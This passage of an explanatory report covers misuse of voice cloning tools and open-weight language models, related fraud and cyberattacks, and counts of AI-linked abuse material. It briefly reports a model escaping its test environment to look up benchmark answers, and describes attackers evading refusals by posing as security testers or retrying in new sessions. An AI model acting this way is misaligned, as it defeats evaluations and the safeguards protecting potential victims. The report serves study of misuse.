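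Copies spread before the removal was complete. One developer had saved the code a couple of days earlier and posted it, along with the models, on public sites (PyPI, *VibeVoice*, 2025). Someone else uploaded the larger of the two speech models to Hugging Face on 4 September. In 2026 AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* still offered that model for download with the missing code restored, and noted that the MIT licence remained in force. Microsoft itself kept the smaller model's weights online. Its withdrawal therefore made VibeVoice a little harder to find and set up, but people could still use it to clone voices.

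AEmotion Studio repeats Microsoft's list of protections (a spoken disclaimer, a watermark and a log of users' requests) and describes all three as built into the weights. The log can't be, since Microsoft can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

Microsoft tried a different approach that December, when it released a smaller and faster model, VibeVoice-Realtime, without the acoustic tokenizer, so users can choose among preset voices but can't add their own. AEmotion Studio, which has good reason to want the tokenizer, treats the 25 presets as the complete set. The safeguard may hold up, which is rare for an open-weight model, because Microsoft left out a component instead of training the model to refuse. The model was popular even without cloning, with more than 268,000 downloads in a month. But people who want cloning can still use the August version.

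Microsoft also compared VibeVoice-Realtime with VALL-E 2, the successor to the model it had withheld. In the kind of voice comparison described above, which measures how closely a system's speech matches the original speaker, VALL-E 2 scored 0.643 and VibeVoice-Realtime scored 0.695. By the end of 2025, then, Microsoft was giving away a model that imitated voices at least as well as one it had not released, though users could not choose whom it imitated.

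Other open-weight models had no such limit. On a second test in the same comparison, MaskGCT, whose weights are public, scored 0.714, close to the 0.762 of Seed-TTS, a closed model from TikTok's owner ByteDance. In January 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-TTS, which can copy a voice from about three seconds of speech. Criminals who run these models themselves don't need an account that a provider could close.

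### Tests of commercial products

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six commercial voice cloning products. Its researchers tried to copy a colleague's voice from existing audio. They also checked whether each product had a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent, and how much each company learned about its customers. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps to prevent misuse. The details below come from IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) and from Claburn in The Register.

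| Product | Proof of the speaker's consent | Could customers sign up with only a name and email address? |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick-box or similar declaration | No |
| Speechify | Tick-box or similar declaration | Yes |
| PlayHT | Tick-box or similar declaration | Yes |
| Lovo | Tick-box or similar declaration | Yes |
| Descript | Recorded statement, easy to get round | Yes |
| Resemble AI | A technical check, also imperfect | No |

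ElevenLabs had promised new safeguards two years earlier. It asked customers for more than an email address, but still relied on their assurance that the speaker had agreed. The news site Proof had found similar practices across eight voice cloning platforms in 2024.

Consumer Reports tested only six products, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the test relied partly on the companies' own reports and that some companies did not reply. The test also can't show which products criminals use. Even with a small sample, though, it establishes that an ordinary customer could clone a voice without permission on four well-known services.

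Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July and written with a group of law students, reports a newer test that covers only Speechify. The testers found that the company now asked people to read out a script before cloning a voice but did not verify what they read, so the script stopped nobody. They cloned the voices of a private individual and Joe Biden, and got the service to read the texts of several common scams. The complaint comes from campaigners who want regulators to act, and no court has ruled on it. If the campaigners are right, the script is worse than the tick-box in one respect, because it gives the public the impression that somebody is checking.

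### What the tools added to three deceptions

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received an automated call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. A magician told NBC News that a political consultant had paid him to make the recording, which he said took under 20 minutes and cost about a dollar using ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges over the calls in 2025.

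By then ElevenLabs already charged for custom voices, but a dollar would not deter a political operation. A working list of blocked voices would have been a better defence, since a sitting president's voice is an obvious one to include. However, the consultant could have made the same call without AI by hiring one of the comedians who had imitated Biden for years, or could have sent the same false advice in anonymous messages. The tool made the deception cheaper and more convincing, and fewer people had to know about it.

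Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Hong Kong police believed the criminals had made the fakes from recordings available online. Nobody has publicly identified the software, so there is no basis for blaming the theft on a particular developer or for saying whether the criminals used a hosted model or a downloaded one.

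Criminals had stolen similar sums before any of the tools described here came out. Hassan's letters mention a bank manager in Hong Kong who authorised $35 million in transfers in 2020 after a call from a cloned voice, and a British energy company that lost more than $240,000 the same way in 2019. Fraudsters often impersonate company bosses by email alone. But the Arup employee reportedly thought the first message was a scam, and believed it only after seeing familiar faces on the call. Of the three cases, this one gives the best reason to think the fraud would have failed without AI.

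In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone had been impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. That summer the State Department reported that an impostor posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio had contacted foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal and left voicemails for some of them. A Consumer Reports policy analyst cited the case as a sign that such fakes can threaten national security when the organization delivered a petition about voice cloning to the Federal Trade Commission. Investigators have not publicly named the tool. Recordings of officials' speeches are widely available online, so any voice cloning model would have sufficed. The impostor also sent ordinary text messages under a false name, which requires no AI. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very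 sophisticated.

These cases became public because they involved a president, a fortune or a cabinet member. Most victims of impersonation fraud are people like the three New Hampshire families who lost around $20,000 between them to a man sentenced in 2025. They said they had heard a relative's voice, and one described a son's voice "full of terror". The voices may well have been clones, but scammers ran the same trick for years with an accomplice crying down a bad line. People find it hard to tell a clone from the real person, so they probably can't tell a clone from a good actor either. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) quotes an executive at the security company Pindrop who thinks the pace of these scams and the believability of the voices have fundamentally changed, though Pindrop sells tools for detecting them.

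To identify the software, an investigator needs a recording of the call and logs kept by the developer. Few people record a call they believe is from a relative. The robocall left both kinds of evidence because it went to thousands of phones and came from a hosted service, but a fraud against one person using a downloaded model usually leaves no recording or logs. Hosted tools are therefore likely to be over-represented among the few traceable cases, and their share of those cases is a poor guide to how much fraud comes from open-weight models.

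### Competition, inexperience and open research

In January 2023 ElevenLabs seemed to be a small firm with little money that hadn't yet built its safeguards, and it changed its rules within days of the first bad publicity. By March 2025 being small and new no longer explained its weak safeguards. Investors had valued the company at $1.1 billion more than a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur, so it could easily have paid for a consent check like OpenAI's.

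Competition explains the later period better, although the evidence is indirect. Recorded Future (2023) found that many cloning services were free and that the others rarely cost more than $5 a month. At those prices, customers can easily switch if a service makes them record a statement first, and three of ElevenLabs' rivals in the Consumer Reports test did not require one. But Descript and Resemble AI sold stricter products in the same market, so competition did not force the other four companies to rely on a tick-box. Internal messages about why those four had nothing stricter would settle the question, as such messages partly did for xAI's images.

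Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, told a Senate committee that when one technology company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one "steps in to fill the void". His example was Facebook, which cut back on viral videos and lost ground to TikTok. The history of voice cloning fits this pattern only loosely, because ElevenLabs had released its tool more than a year before OpenAI announced that it was holding one back. OpenAI then kept its restrictions while ElevenLabs grew. OpenAI had little to lose by doing so, since cloning was a sideline and a scandal over a faked politician might have damaged ChatGPT.

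The habits of open research are the most likely explanation for the VibeVoice release. Microsoft's researchers described it as a way to advance collaboration in their field, and a leading conference later accepted their work. Competition and inexperience do not explain the release very well, because Microsoft had plenty of staff, already required recorded consent in its hosted service, and had written down the risk of fraud. The version without the tokenizer suggests that Microsoft could have published much of the same work in August without letting people clone voices.

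xAI is the most awkward case for any single explanation. It had the same owner and many of the same rivals when it launched a strict voice tool as when it launched a lax image editor. The voice tool came after the scandal over Grok's pictures, and its customers are mostly businesses and developers, who lose little by reading out a phrase. The law may have mattered too. xAI offers cloning only in the United States, and not in Illinois, where people can sue companies that collect their voiceprints without consent.

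## Open-weight language models, scams and cyberattacks

A large language model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, yet several companies let anyone download theirs for free. They often do this to catch up with a competitor, so these models are useful for studying how competition affects safeguards.

### Why companies give weights away

Programmers who build on a free model find its faults and write tools for it, and the model's developer can use their improvements. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in April 2023 that Meta, unlike some competitors, did not sell cloud computing, so it gained when the industry settled on the same basic tools. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he added that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not hurt its revenue. Free models hurt companies that sell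 access, such as OpenAI. Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed model, because Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone.

Free weights also limit what competitors can charge. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1. Other companies could also host R1 and charge even less. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gave only a temporary lead, and that publishing research earned respect and attracted talented staff.

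Governments see open models as a source of national influence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House wrote that these models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Two weeks later, OpenAI released gpt-oss and said it wanted the world to build on American technology.

These motives give a company little reason to add safeguards that make its model less attractive to the programmers it wants to win over. Casper and colleagues think private developers have limited incentives to work on sturdy safeguards for open models, partly because the research may fail and, even if it succeeded, the safeguards would withstand only some tampering.

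### From LLaMA to DeepSeek R1

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. This restriction depended on every recipient keeping the files private, and about a week later somebody posted them on 4chan. Researchers at Stanford soon turned the smallest version into a working chatbot for less than $600. In May, a Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that Meta was the clear winner because volunteers were improving its model for free.

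Meta deliberately published Llama 2 that July. Meta allowed commercial use but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get special permission, which kept the model from its largest competitors. More than 350 people had tried to get harmful answers from the chat version, and Meta had trained it to refuse such requests. Anyone with a model's weights can remove refusal training, and Meta also published a base version that had never had this training.

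Authors who sued Meta for copyright infringement obtained some of its internal messages. In October 2023 Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, wrote that the company's goal had to be GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and that "we need to learn how to build frontier and win this race". Staff also discussed training on pirated books to match the leading models. The messages are strong evidence that rivalry drove Meta and made it more willing to take legal risks. But they concern performance and copyright, so they are not evidence that Meta cut protections against misuse to save time.

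In September 2023 Mistral, a French start-up founded that spring, released its first model by posting a download link on X. Two of its three founders had worked on LLaMA. The company described the chat version as a quick demonstration and acknowledged that it "does not have any moderation mechanism". 404 Media soon reported that it would readily give instructions for violent crimes. Inexperience and competition could both explain the release without safeguards, since Mistral was small and in a hurry to prove itself. Belief in openness is a less likely explanation, because in February 2024 Mistral made its strongest model, Mistral Large, available only through hosted services.

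DeepSeek R1 was a much more capable model with similarly weak protections. Researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on it, and it refused none. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. On 31 January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though not all his colleagues agreed.

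### OpenAI delays gpt-oss and tests the worst case

OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would publish an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2, and then postponed the release twice. In July Altman said the second delay was for more safety tests, since nobody can recall weights after publication. Moonshot released a large open model, Kimi K2, the same day. Competition was probably one reason OpenAI decided to publish weights, but the company still delayed the release to run the tests.

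In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that a criminal would alter gpt-oss, so they trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles in which a program has to break into a practice system. They then compared the altered versions with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with open models from other companies.

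The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "high" danger level in both fields. Compared with existing open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI cited these results as one reason for publishing the weights.

The tests may still understate the risk, because a well-funded attacker could train the model for longer or combine it with better tools later. The comparison with other open models also shares a common weakness of marginal-risk arguments, which is that a more dangerous release by DeepSeek or Alibaba could be used to justify a more dangerous one by OpenAI.

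### Moonshot removes hacking material

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data can protect against misuse for longer than refusal training, because an attacker then has to teach the model the missing subject. But Casper and colleagues say a model might still learn a dangerous skill from harmless data, and hacking is a likely example because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

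Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 is a rare test of this with figures for both versions. Moonshot made the model by further training Kimi K3, which had nearly three trillion parameters. Constantin reports that K3 had attracted scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot noticed that the new model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the further training increased. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how the company traced this to security-related text in the training data and security tasks among the training exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

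The company's test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's normal defences switched on. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The released version scored 81% on this test, the version trained with the security material scored 90.5%, and K3 scored 33.3%.

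The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved 81% within three attempts. More attempts might recover much of the difference, and an attacker running the model at home can make as many as they like. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a fourth attempt would raise the success rate to about 89%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the actual gain would be smaller.

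Most of the improvement over K3 therefore came from training that did not include the security material, which supports the worry about harmless data. However, Moonshot began with K3, which had already learned from its own training data, so this did not test keeping a model ignorant from the start. The new programming exercises may have taught the model to use its existing knowledge better. Filtering the original data as well might have achieved more, but it would have required training a new model from scratch.

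Moonshot said it cut K3.1 Pro's hacking ability because its general rule is to avoid publishing weights that would push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The cut was small, but it moved the model from almost five points above DeepSeek's rival open model to almost five points below, which kept Moonshot from publishing the strongest open hacking model in its own comparison. However, the rule covers only advances to the frontier. Moonshot justified the release by saying K3.1 Pro was behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months, so the hacking ability it can publish will rise as those models improve.

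In the two-firm example, a developer skips any safeguard that loses it more in sales than it saves in penalties. Moonshot AI accepted a lower score than a direct competitor on a skill that security professionals pay for, and argued in the same announcement that open models help organisations check their own software. It probably lost few other customers, though. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* leads with general programming, where the model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a well-known test and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by more than seven points. A company can more easily adopt a safeguard that barely affects the figures it advertises.

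Moonshot may also have worried about governments. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and a week before the launch China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware. The proposal came too late to have caused the change in training, though Moonshot may have expected it. Whatever the motive, the release shows that an open-weight developer in a close race can weaken its product slightly for safety, but it doesn't show that a developer would accept a large loss.

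### What other developers disclose

Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports and model descriptions of ten popular families of open language models from 2025. They chose the most downloaded model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released such a model that year. The table shows how much each developer wrote about keeping harmful material out of training.

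| Model | Developer | Length of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A dedicated section |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph |
| Nemotron Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML, a Chinese university group | No mention |
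| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention |

Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, and none of the ten developers mentioned a staged release, a way to trace copies of the model, or training designed to resist tampering.

All five American companies wrote something about safe training data, but only one of the five Asian developers did. The American companies are large and have reputations to protect in other businesses, so size could explain the pattern as well as nationality. Developers may also have used safeguards they didn't describe. Some of the six descriptions concern later safety training, which is easier to undo, rather than the original data. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published separate models that check for harmful content. These help honest companies that build products, but criminals can leave them out.

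### The predictions of 2023

When LLaMA leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Two senators wrote to Zuckerberg that June with similar fears about spam, fraud and malware. Gordon Crovitz, who helps run the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, had already predicted that ChatGPT would be the most powerful tool for spreading misinformation that had ever been on the internet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed. They argued that the hard part of a disinformation campaign had always been getting people to read and believe false stories, not writing them.

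So far, the evidence on disinformation favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024. OpenAI described five covert influence campaigns that had used its models by May of that year, and rated none above the second step of its six-step scale for reach. Meta has an interest in a low figure, since it publishes open models and runs the social networks, and fact-checkers may not recognise AI-written text. Even so, a flood of disinformation as large as some people predicted in 2023 would have been hard to miss.

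Ladish's prediction about spam was more accurate. The security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University trained a detector on emails from before and after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025, but only 14% of the emails in which a criminal poses as a boss or business partner to request money. These percentages don't measure changes in how much spam people received or how much money they lost. Spammers may have used AI mainly to correct their grammar.

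Personalised phishing also worked in a 2024 trial, in which Heiding and colleagues had AI models research 101 volunteers online and write each a tailored email. About 54% clicked the link, the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both hosted rather than open-weight, so the experiment also shows how little refusal training helps against scams. A friendly email about someone's research interests contains nothing obviously harmful for a filter to detect, because only the sender knows that the link is malicious.

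### Criminal chatbots and hosted accounts

WormGPT, the first well-known chatbot for criminals, went on sale in 2023. Its seller claimed to have built it on GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021. If so, it did not need LLaMA or any other model released in 2023. The seller closed it within weeks of the first news reports. Many imitators were commercial chatbots with instructions for getting around their refusals, or frauds aimed at other criminals.

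In 2025 Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks examined two newer products that used the WormGPT name. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other sent its customers' requests to xAI's hosted model, Grok. Customers of either product might reasonably have thought they were buying a model built specially for crime.

Government hackers also use both open-weight and hosted models. In November 2025 Google reported that a Russian military intelligence group had attacked Ukraine with malware that requested commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's open-weight model. The requests went through Hugging Face's servers, so in this case the hosting company could have spotted and blocked them. Google also found experimental malware that requested help from Gemini, Google's hosted model, in disguising its code.

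The most serious publicly documented cases from 2025 involved hosted models. Anthropic reported in August that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. The hackers told Claude that they were testing defences for a security company, and it did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. OpenAI reported that between February 2024 and October 2025 it had shut down more than 40 networks that broke its rules. It found that these networks mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods, and that people used ChatGPT to recognise scams up to three times as often as to commit them.

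Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including attacks by suspected state-sponsored groups and a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. The company thinks the danger comes more from people carrying out every stage of an attack faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, than from AI inventing new attacks. The criminals used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos models, and in that case someone was trying to copy the model's abilities rather than attack a victim. This may be because the newer models had tighter controls or because fewer people had used them.

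As with cloned voices, a count of published cases would make hosted models look worse than they are, because Alibaba and DeepSeek cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable rather than typical. The cases do show that attackers did serious damage with hosted models despite monitoring and refusal training, so they did not need open weights.

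Closing an account stops an attacker only until they find another. Criminals steal or fraudulently open accounts with AI companies and resell the access, which hides the real user from the company. Microsoft sued one such group in December 2024. The group had used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's hosted AI services and sold access to others, who used it to make sexual images of celebrities and other banned content.

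### The rise since September 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. Organisations in several sectors had suffered outages or break-ins. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect a language model to hacking tools so that it can plan and carry out an attack with little supervision. Security professionals originally designed these frameworks to test their clients' defences. The NCSC attributed the speed and low cost of the attacks to the frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

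The agency found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the frameworks are currently easy to detect because they try so many things at once. For victims, the main change is that attackers can now find an exposed password or forgotten server in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

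The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Its analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November that many of them get by with older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, they try again in a new session. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hackers gave the AI only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw.

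Those older models were available before September, so they alone cannot explain the timing of the rise. The most common framework, Artex, appeared in August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes how it can turn any large language model into a hacking tool, and quotes an FBI warning that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, acknowledged in October that criminals were abusing it and later removed it from GitHub. By then other people had copied and adapted it, as they had with Microsoft's VibeVoice. The release of Artex fits the timing better than the release of any one model, though by the autumn attackers also had stronger open models to choose from.

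The NCSC gave no figures for the rise, and some of it may be attackers who used to work by hand. Earlier in November, officials had said that a surge in newly discovered software flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI to find old, unpatched flaws without exploiting the new ones.

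The agency also did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to hosted ones. An attacker with a framework like Artex can switch between the two kinds of model, so even a complete count for one month might not show which kind attackers depended on.

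## How much misuse there is and how it is counted

Most totals for AI misuse count reports, complaints or files. These numbers rise when people misuse AI more, but also when a company scans more material or a hotline becomes better known. The largest figure in circulation is 1.5 million American reports linking generative AI to child sexual exploitation in 2025, most of which came from one company checking its training data.

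### Reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States

American companies must report any CSAM they find to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). They don't have to report sexual deepfakes of adults, so the most detailed official figures cover only children.

According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. Before training its models, Amazon had scanned billions of publicly available items for known abuse images, with the software set to flag even doubtful matches. Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 flagged items, and they confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false matches, and the company retracted those reports.

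Nearly three-quarters of the 1.5 million reports came from filtering training data, which is a safeguard. Amazon said none of its reports involved AI-generated material.

The public took about six months to find this out. The CyberTipline form has a single box labelled "Generative AI", and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies tick it for AI-generated pictures, written requests for them, and old photographs found in training data. In July 2025 The New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article. That September NCMEC (2025) announced that reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, but did not break the number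 down.

Bloomberg reported the explanation in January 2026. Its story, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), quotes the head of the CyberTipline calling Amazon's volume "an outlier". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained very little detail and did not include the files.

The 2024 figure may have the same problem on a smaller scale. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If the division ticked the same box on all of them, they make up nearly half of the 67,000.

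NCMEC has since published a breakdown for 2025:

| What the report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in Amazon's training data, nearly all false matches | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| A user altering a CSAM file with AI, or otherwise putting one into an AI tool, with no written prompt | 145,000 |
| A user uploading a file and asking in writing for AI-generated CSAM | 30,000 |
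| A user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as sexual chats | 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little detail to say what | 133,000 |

The rows add up to about 1.43 million, and rounding may explain much of the difference from 1.5 million. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines the three rows about users making, seeking or possessing such material into a total of 182,000. This is the best available figure for actual misuse, but four-fifths of it comes from reports with no written prompt, so it is unclear what those users wanted the AI to do. The total also includes attempts, some of which the service presumably refused.

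The count of reported misuse is a poor guide to which models people misuse most, because it depends on how closely each company monitors its users and how much it reports. A company that doesn't monitor its users adds nothing to the count. Misuse of an open-weight model run at home is counted only if the user uploads the result to a service that checks for it.

Even without Amazon, percentages can be misleading. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* reports that Childlight, a child safety institute, calculated a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023. Childlight warns that reporting practices can make it look as if there has been a surge. In more than 200,000 of the 400,000 reports, NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played.

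NCMEC also counts files and victims. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that reported them had labelled only about 11,000, so relying on company labels would have missed most of the AI-generated material. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom investigators identified as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. This is a minimum, because investigators identify only some of the children in the pictures they see. Many of the offenders were people in the child's life.

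### What British analysts found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds CSAM online and gets it taken down. Its analysts examine each file, so its counts avoid the false matches that affected Amazon's. In January 2026 it announced a 26,362% rise in realistic AI-generated abuse videos, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025 (*AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 2026).

The increase of more than 3,400 videos is serious, but the percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. If analysts had found another 13 videos in 2024, the rise would have been half as large, about 13,000%, with the same number of videos in 2025.

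The IWF's figures for still images showed a different trend. The table uses the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* for 2024, its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* for 2025, and the total in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a bdnews24.com news report.

| Realistic AI-generated CSAM | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | About 7,050 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
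| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | No figure |
| Total | 7,063 | 8,029 | No figure |

IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply, so the total increased by only 14%. This figure covers the same year as the January headline.

News reports in October 2026 emphasised that the count for the first half of the year was already 40% higher than the total for 2025. (They used a slightly lower 2025 figure of 4,512; see Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.) But 2025 was a low year for still images, and the six-month figure is below the 2024 total. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 12,600 images, roughly 80% more than in 2024, which is a large rise but smaller than the comparison with 2025 alone suggests.

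The IWF acknowledges in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its video total depends partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports. Its analysts also think that people who used to make still images moved to video as open-weight video generators became available, which would explain why the image count fell as the video count rose. The IWF does not record this shift systematically.

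The count may also have fallen because more realistic AI images are harder to recognize. When the IWF published its 2024 figures, it recorded an image as AI-generated only if the source or metadata suggested so, and it warned that trained analysts could mistake AI images for photographs. In 2025 the analysts noticed that many AI images no longer had their typical polished look.

Large collections can also shift the total. In 2024 the IWF found its 7,063 realistic files through 193 reports, an average of 37 files each. In 2025 it had 491 reports, with an average of about 16 files each. Reports rose by 154% and files by 14%, so a newspaper could accurately cite either figure but give a very different impression of the growth. AI-generated material was a small part of what analysts saw in both years, and made up 1% of the 449,298 criminal images they recorded in 2025.

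The IWF and the charity Childline also run Report Remove, a service that helps British children get sexual images of themselves taken down. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, the service received 420 reports of images that the child believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and the rise may partly reflect more children knowing about the service. But each report comes from a child who knows about an image and wants it removed, so this figure is a closer measure of harm than a count of files on a website.

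### Asking people directly

Surveys don't depend on a company scanning its files or an analyst recognising a fake. They are also almost the only source of estimates for adults, because the counts of Grok's images on X could not show which images depicted real people without consent.

The broadest survey of adults is *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), in which Umbach and colleagues asked more than 16,000 people in ten countries about "deepfake pornography". About 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share such material.

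A few mistaken answers can distort percentages this small. If one respondent in a hundred misunderstood the question or clicked the wrong answer, those mistakes could account for nearly half of the 2.2%. A survey can also miss victims, because someone whose fake nude circulates in a private chat group may never learn of it.

Thorn, an American non-profit that builds tools to detect child sexual abuse material, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for its *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and about one in eight knew someone who had been targeted. The second figure can't show how many victims there are, because a whole class may know the same girl. The 6% figure represents only about 70 respondents, although sampling error alone would move it by little more than a percentage point.

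Thorn's 6% would mean that roughly two million young Americans have been targets. NCMEC knows of 275 victims whom investigators identified. Even if Thorn's figure were ten times too high, there would have been about 200,000 targets, hundreds of times NCMEC's count. The two counts cover different ages and periods, but most victims clearly never appear in official figures.

The largest estimate comes from a study by UNICEF, Interpol and the child protection network ECPAT in 11 countries. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* estimates that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was one child in 25. According to the notes to UNICEF's statement, the researchers surveyed national samples and scaled up the children's answers. A small error in a populous country could therefore change the total by many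 thousands.

These three surveys cannot show a trend because one covered adults, another covered teenagers and young adults, and the third covered children's experiences in a single year. Repeating any one of them with the same questions would be more useful than adding a fourth. In all three, sexual deepfakes affected a few people in every hundred, which is enough for most large schools to have several victims.

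### Fraud losses that victims connect with AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first counted AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures. According to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, people filed 22,364 complaints that referred to AI that year and reported losing $893 million. This was about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The FBI has no earlier AI figures to compare these with, so it is too soon to say whether they are rising.

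The next table sets the AI losses beside the totals for each kind of fraud, which come from an IC3 brochure.

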